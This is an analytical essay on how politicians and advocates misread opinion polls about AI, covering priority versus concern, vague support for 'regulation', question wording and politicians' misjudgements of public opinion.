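In December 2025, Politico published an article with the headline "Americans hate AI. Which party will benefit?" It quoted Democratic politicians and strategists who urged their party to be "proudly, loudly, without reservations, anti-AI", citing voters' anxiety about energy costs and job losses. Eric Levitz replied in Vox, in *What the public really thinks about AI*, that this was a skewed reading of the polls. AP-NORC had just asked people to name five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026, and only 3% mentioned anything to do with technology,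 AI or social media. Because people could name five problems, most of those who ranked AI fourth or fifth could have included it.

Policymakers can easily mistake a high level of concern for a high priority, because pollsters often ask about AI in words that suggest priority. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The next month, when voters had to choose the country's biggest issue, 1% chose AI. A legislator who relied on the 77% figure and gave AI the time she had promised to health care could find that many of the same voters objected.

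Other readers make the opposite mistake and treat low priority as indifference. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) presented the argument that outside the tech bubble, "Americans really don't care about AI yet", citing AI's 29th place in Blue Rose Research's rankings. It compared AI to social media, which Americans had viewed negatively for ten years without much political action. By contrast, City Journal called the backlash against AI "a red alert for the tech industry", partly because AI had risen fast in the same rankings.

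Voters who rank AI below other issues can still care about it. In November, measures to restrict data centres won almost everywhere they were on the ballot. A voter who puts rent first can vote against a data centre without giving up anything on rent. Her ranking shows that she would give up her preferred AI policy for cheaper housing, but not that she would accept whatever AI policy is adopted.

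A low ranking can also change quickly. In a discussion published by The Argument, Lakshya Jain compared AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. One example picked with hindsight can't show how often low-ranked issues rise this way, and many never do. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that AI labs were in "full panic" about public dislike.

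### Giving one harm the credit for general worry

Because general worry raises people's ratings of every harm, almost any advocate can find a majority that seems to support their cause. The AI industry has done this too. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes advertisements in which the nonprofit arm of an industry-funded political group argued that lawmakers could protect children, jobs and intellectual property by passing standards that let American companies win. But parents who worry about chatbots may have no view on whether American companies win.

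The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, treats worry mainly as a shortage of trust. In its *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity, and the institute proposes building public trust to speed up adoption. That may suit someone who doubts that AI works, but someone who expects to lose her job to AI may trust it completely, and better information about its reliability would only confirm her fear. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, made a similar point in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), saying that many Americans are not convinced that they will be the winners.

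People who work on AI safety can make the same mistake. The consultancy Teneo asked 2,004 UK adults in early 2026 to pick AI's most important drawback from six arguments. Its report, *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), summarises the result as "Safety – not jobs – is now the focus", because 47% picked one of the two arguments that Teneo classed as safety and security. The head of an institute that tests advanced AI might quote the 47% when asking for a bigger budget. But 22% picked fraud and abuse, which are mostly matters for banks and the police. Another 24% picked the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do irreversible harm in unpredictable ways. That argument is the closest of the six to loss of control, though some of the people who picked it may have been objecting mainly to slow regulation.

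### From "regulation" to a particular law

Levitz cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of voters wanted the government to put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of developing AI as fast as possible, while 9% wanted the reverse. Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect* cites a figure of about 80% and says of AI that "everyone basically hates it". But people can want rules for a technology without hating it, as they do with medicines and aircraft. In Gallup's polling, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have the most advanced AI.

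The campaign group Public Citizen went further in a memo to lawmakers, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), writing that voters in both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Polls on specific measures do not justify the word "prohibition". The table combines results from AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, Center for Data Innovation's *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) and the January 2026 survey by Toscano and Stone.

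| Proposal | Poll | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| "Guardrails" rather than no regulation | AI Policy Institute, 2026, competitive Senate states | 81% |
| Legal liability for AI companies that harm children | Toscano and Stone, 2026 | About 80% |
| Employers must report layoffs caused by AI | Toscano and Stone, 2026 | 76% |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | 66% |
| States free to regulate AI | Toscano and Stone, 2026 | 62% |
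| Ban on AI-generated content in political campaigns | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | 57% |
| New taxes on AI models | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | 24% |
| Ban on new AI research | Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | 22% |

These figures are from 2024, and a ban on research may well be more popular now. Even then, only 35% opposed it, meaning many people had no firm view. But the range is too wide for "regulation" to stand for any one of these measures, and "guardrails" is even vaguer. A company that wants one light national standard and a campaigner who wants a moratorium could both cite the 81% as support.

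The dispute over state AI laws shows how policymakers could misread general support for regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, argued that the order defied the will of voters, and cited two polls. In one, more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, which is fair evidence because it mentions the states. In the other, supporters of more AI regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 points, but those supporters could include people who want a single national law to replace the state laws.

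Toscano and Stone came closer to testing the order itself. They told each respondent that a Democratic or Republican candidate held one of three positions on AI, chosen at random, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that person. Candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harms to children gained support among both Trump and Harris voters. Republican-aligned voters nationwide were fairly neutral on candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in some of the more heavily sampled states, such as Louisiana and Michigan, were more hostile. Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say would change their vote, but the experiment suggests that the parties' agreement on "regulation" does not extend to who should do the regulating.

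People can also be concerned about both AI and its regulation. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by a group that campaigns for free speech, found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI and 72% were at least somewhat concerned about government regulation. At least 44% must have been concerned about both (72 + 72 − 100). A legislator who saw only one of these figures would misjudge those people.

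The University of Maryland (2025) reports that majorities in both parties favoured five specific proposals before Congress. These results are good evidence of public support for those proposals, though they are weak evidence that the public would support any other.

### Who wrote the question

In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project released polls from the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, two members of Congress who had written a bill to stop states from making or enforcing laws on the development of AI models. The campaign group, which opposes the bill, reported in *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) that wide majorities were against efforts to "water down" chatbot safety laws. Few people would support anything described that way. If a group that supports the bill asked the same constituents whether one national standard should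 replace a patchwork of state rules, it would probably get a more favorable answer.

The answer options in a poll can matter as much as the question. Toscano and Stone asked voters whether they saw AI's effect on society as "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting", with no neutral option, and found that 71% had a negative view. Two months later, Blue Rose Research found 44% optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic.

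Toscano and Stone's institute had already campaigned against blocking state AI laws, and they defend the survey as neutral by noting that several respondents complained it was biased towards the AI industry. These complaints show that some people dislike AI intensely, but they are weak evidence about the wording because they come from the few people who chose to write a comment. Still, a sponsor's interest isn't a reason to discard a poll. Blue Rose Research works for Democrats, some of whom wanted to campaign against AI, and it still published the more optimistic figure.

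Two accounts of British opinion also differ in a way that fits their writers' interests. *UK Compass* concludes that the public "has already made up its mind on AI" and that people in power should pay attention. Teneo, which sells advice on persuasion, concludes that Britain is "still persuadable", but its own experiment gives limited evidence for this. Of the arguments for AI that it tested, only the one about better public services, such as shorter hospital waiting times, measurably shifted opinion, raising support from 45% to 56%.

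A summary can also contain mistakes. *Crossed Wires* (2026), from another consultancy, FGS Global, reports a "43-point gap" between the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) over data centres. But by its own figures, 54% of the public and 26% of MPs favour a cap on the number of data centres, a gap of 28 points. That gap is still too large to be chance, even with 101 MPs in the sample.

### How well politicians know public opinion

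Research suggests that a legislator's own sense of what voters think would be a poor substitute for these polls. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 US state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. Good Authority reports that in an earlier version of the study, conservative politicians were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on average, and liberal ones by several. A follow-up survey suggested that campaigns and elections had not corrected these errors.

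Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found the same conservative bias outside the United States, among a majority of politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in four countries to estimate what percentage of the public supported various proposals, and compared more than 10,000 estimates with the real figures. The politicians made large errors and were regularly wrong about which side had the majority. They did hardly better than ordinary citizens, and they misjudged even their own party's voters.

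Staff don't reliably correct these errors. Senior aides in the US Congress also misjudge what constituents want, partly because they assume that others share their views and partly because of their contact with businesses and conservative groups. Researchers interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describe a similar "false consensus effect", in which members of an elite believe that the public agrees with them.

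If officials project their own views onto the public, they may underestimate how much the public wants AI safety rules, since people with backgrounds like theirs cared less about safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Campaigners' memos citing 80% majorities push officials' estimates up. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect, since no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked officials to estimate public opinion on AI.

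The nearest evidence is Teneo's, which also surveyed 502 UK technology professionals and 102 MPs about the six arguments against AI.

| Argument against AI | Public: most important drawback | Technology staff: most likely to persuade the public | MPs: most likely to persuade MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable, irreversible harm | 24% | 16% | 29% |
| Fraud and abuse | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 15% | 23% | 17% |
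| Damage to creative industries | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Surveillance and bias | 11% | 20% | 5% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 6% | 8% | 8% |

Only 16% of the technology staff picked the public's leading worry, about the 17% expected from guessing at random among six arguments. Their most common guess was jobs. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the staff had to say what would persuade people, while the public had to say what was most important. The staff also overestimated public optimism about AI. More than seven in ten agreed that most people were already persuaded of its benefits, but the public was split almost evenly between optimists and pessimists.

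Teneo says that political concern "reflects public concern", since the MPs also favoured the two safety arguments. But the MPs were judging their colleagues, so their answers don't show whether they know what the public thinks.

### Whether worry should set priorities at all

A legislator who avoids all these mistakes and learns exactly which harms worry her constituents most must still decide how much those worries should influence what she funds. Scholars of risk have long disagreed about this.

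One side holds that people are bad judges of rare or technical dangers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Governments that follow public fear will spend too much on dramatic dangers and too little on duller ones that do more damage. People also get technical facts wrong, such as whether generative AI can only do what humans tell it to. On this view, public worry is a reason to inform people, and governments should set budgets using the best estimates of how likely and how large each harm is.

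The other side replies that people are weighing things those estimates leave out. In the 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts' ratings of a hazard closely tracked how many people it was likely to kill each year. Other people's ratings depended more on qualities such as whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Two AI programs might each wrongly harm 100 people a year, one by giving diet advice to users who chose it and the other by cutting people's welfare payments without their consent. They have the same number of victims, but it is not irrational to worry more about the welfare program. The Germans in Ehret's experiment, who tended to prohibit an algorithm that created jobs but took data without consent, may have been reasoning this way.

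Distrust can be a reason to think a risk is larger, as well as a reason to think it is unfair. An expert may estimate that a system is safe provided its operators follow the rules, but someone who doubts that they will has reason to think the risk is higher than the estimate. In Teneo's report, only 29% trusted technology companies to manage the future of AI, and 19% trusted the government.

Experts' judgements also reflect values. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) review research in which experts tended to be especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. They warn that leaving policy to the most knowledgeable could exclude the people who perceive the most risk. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom had worked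 in technical fields. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it.

People's beliefs about whether AI would benefit them or society affected their support for using it but not for governing it. Their values affected both, including how much they favoured equality, how far they avoided risks in general and how sceptical they were of new technology. Sunstein's side could say that support for rules therefore reflects temperament more than evidence about AI. Slovic's side could answer that voters are entitled to decide how cautious or equal a society should be. The data, which predate ChatGPT, fit both positions.

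More recent evidence suggests that experts and the public disagree more about AI's effects than about whether to control it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found in 2025 that experts were far more positive than the public about AI's likely impact on jobs and the economy. According to the Benton Institute's summary, published under the same title, similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation. A legislator can therefore support more control of AI without choosing between the two groups, but she has to choose when deciding which harm to address first.

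Critics of public fear usually have in mind a danger that frightens the public but that experts consider small. Loss of control partly reverses this pattern, because some of the most alarmed people are specialists, while most voters rank AI well below the cost of living. Letting experts set priorities could therefore mean spending more on loss of control than the public asks for. But experts have no long record of past cases to work from, as they do with road deaths or fraud, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, so they have a stronger claim to know better than the public about harms they can already count.

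One compromise is for experts to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, and for the public to decide how much each one matters. These roles are hard to separate, because experts make a value judgement when they choose which harms to count, and because a rating of concern combines how likely people think a harm is with how much it matters to them. A person who is "very concerned" about loss of control may think it likely, or may think it unlikely but unforgivable. Public concern can also help experts estimate harms. Dreksler and colleagues point out that surveys are especially valuable for monitoring effects of AI that are difficult to measure. Parents, for example, may notice what a chatbot is doing to their children before the effects appear in official statistics.

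In the country where five million people worry mainly about their jobs, the minister could accept the experts' advice and pay for the tests. She would then have to defend the tests with evidence about the danger, and those five million people could still reasonably ask what she was doing for them.
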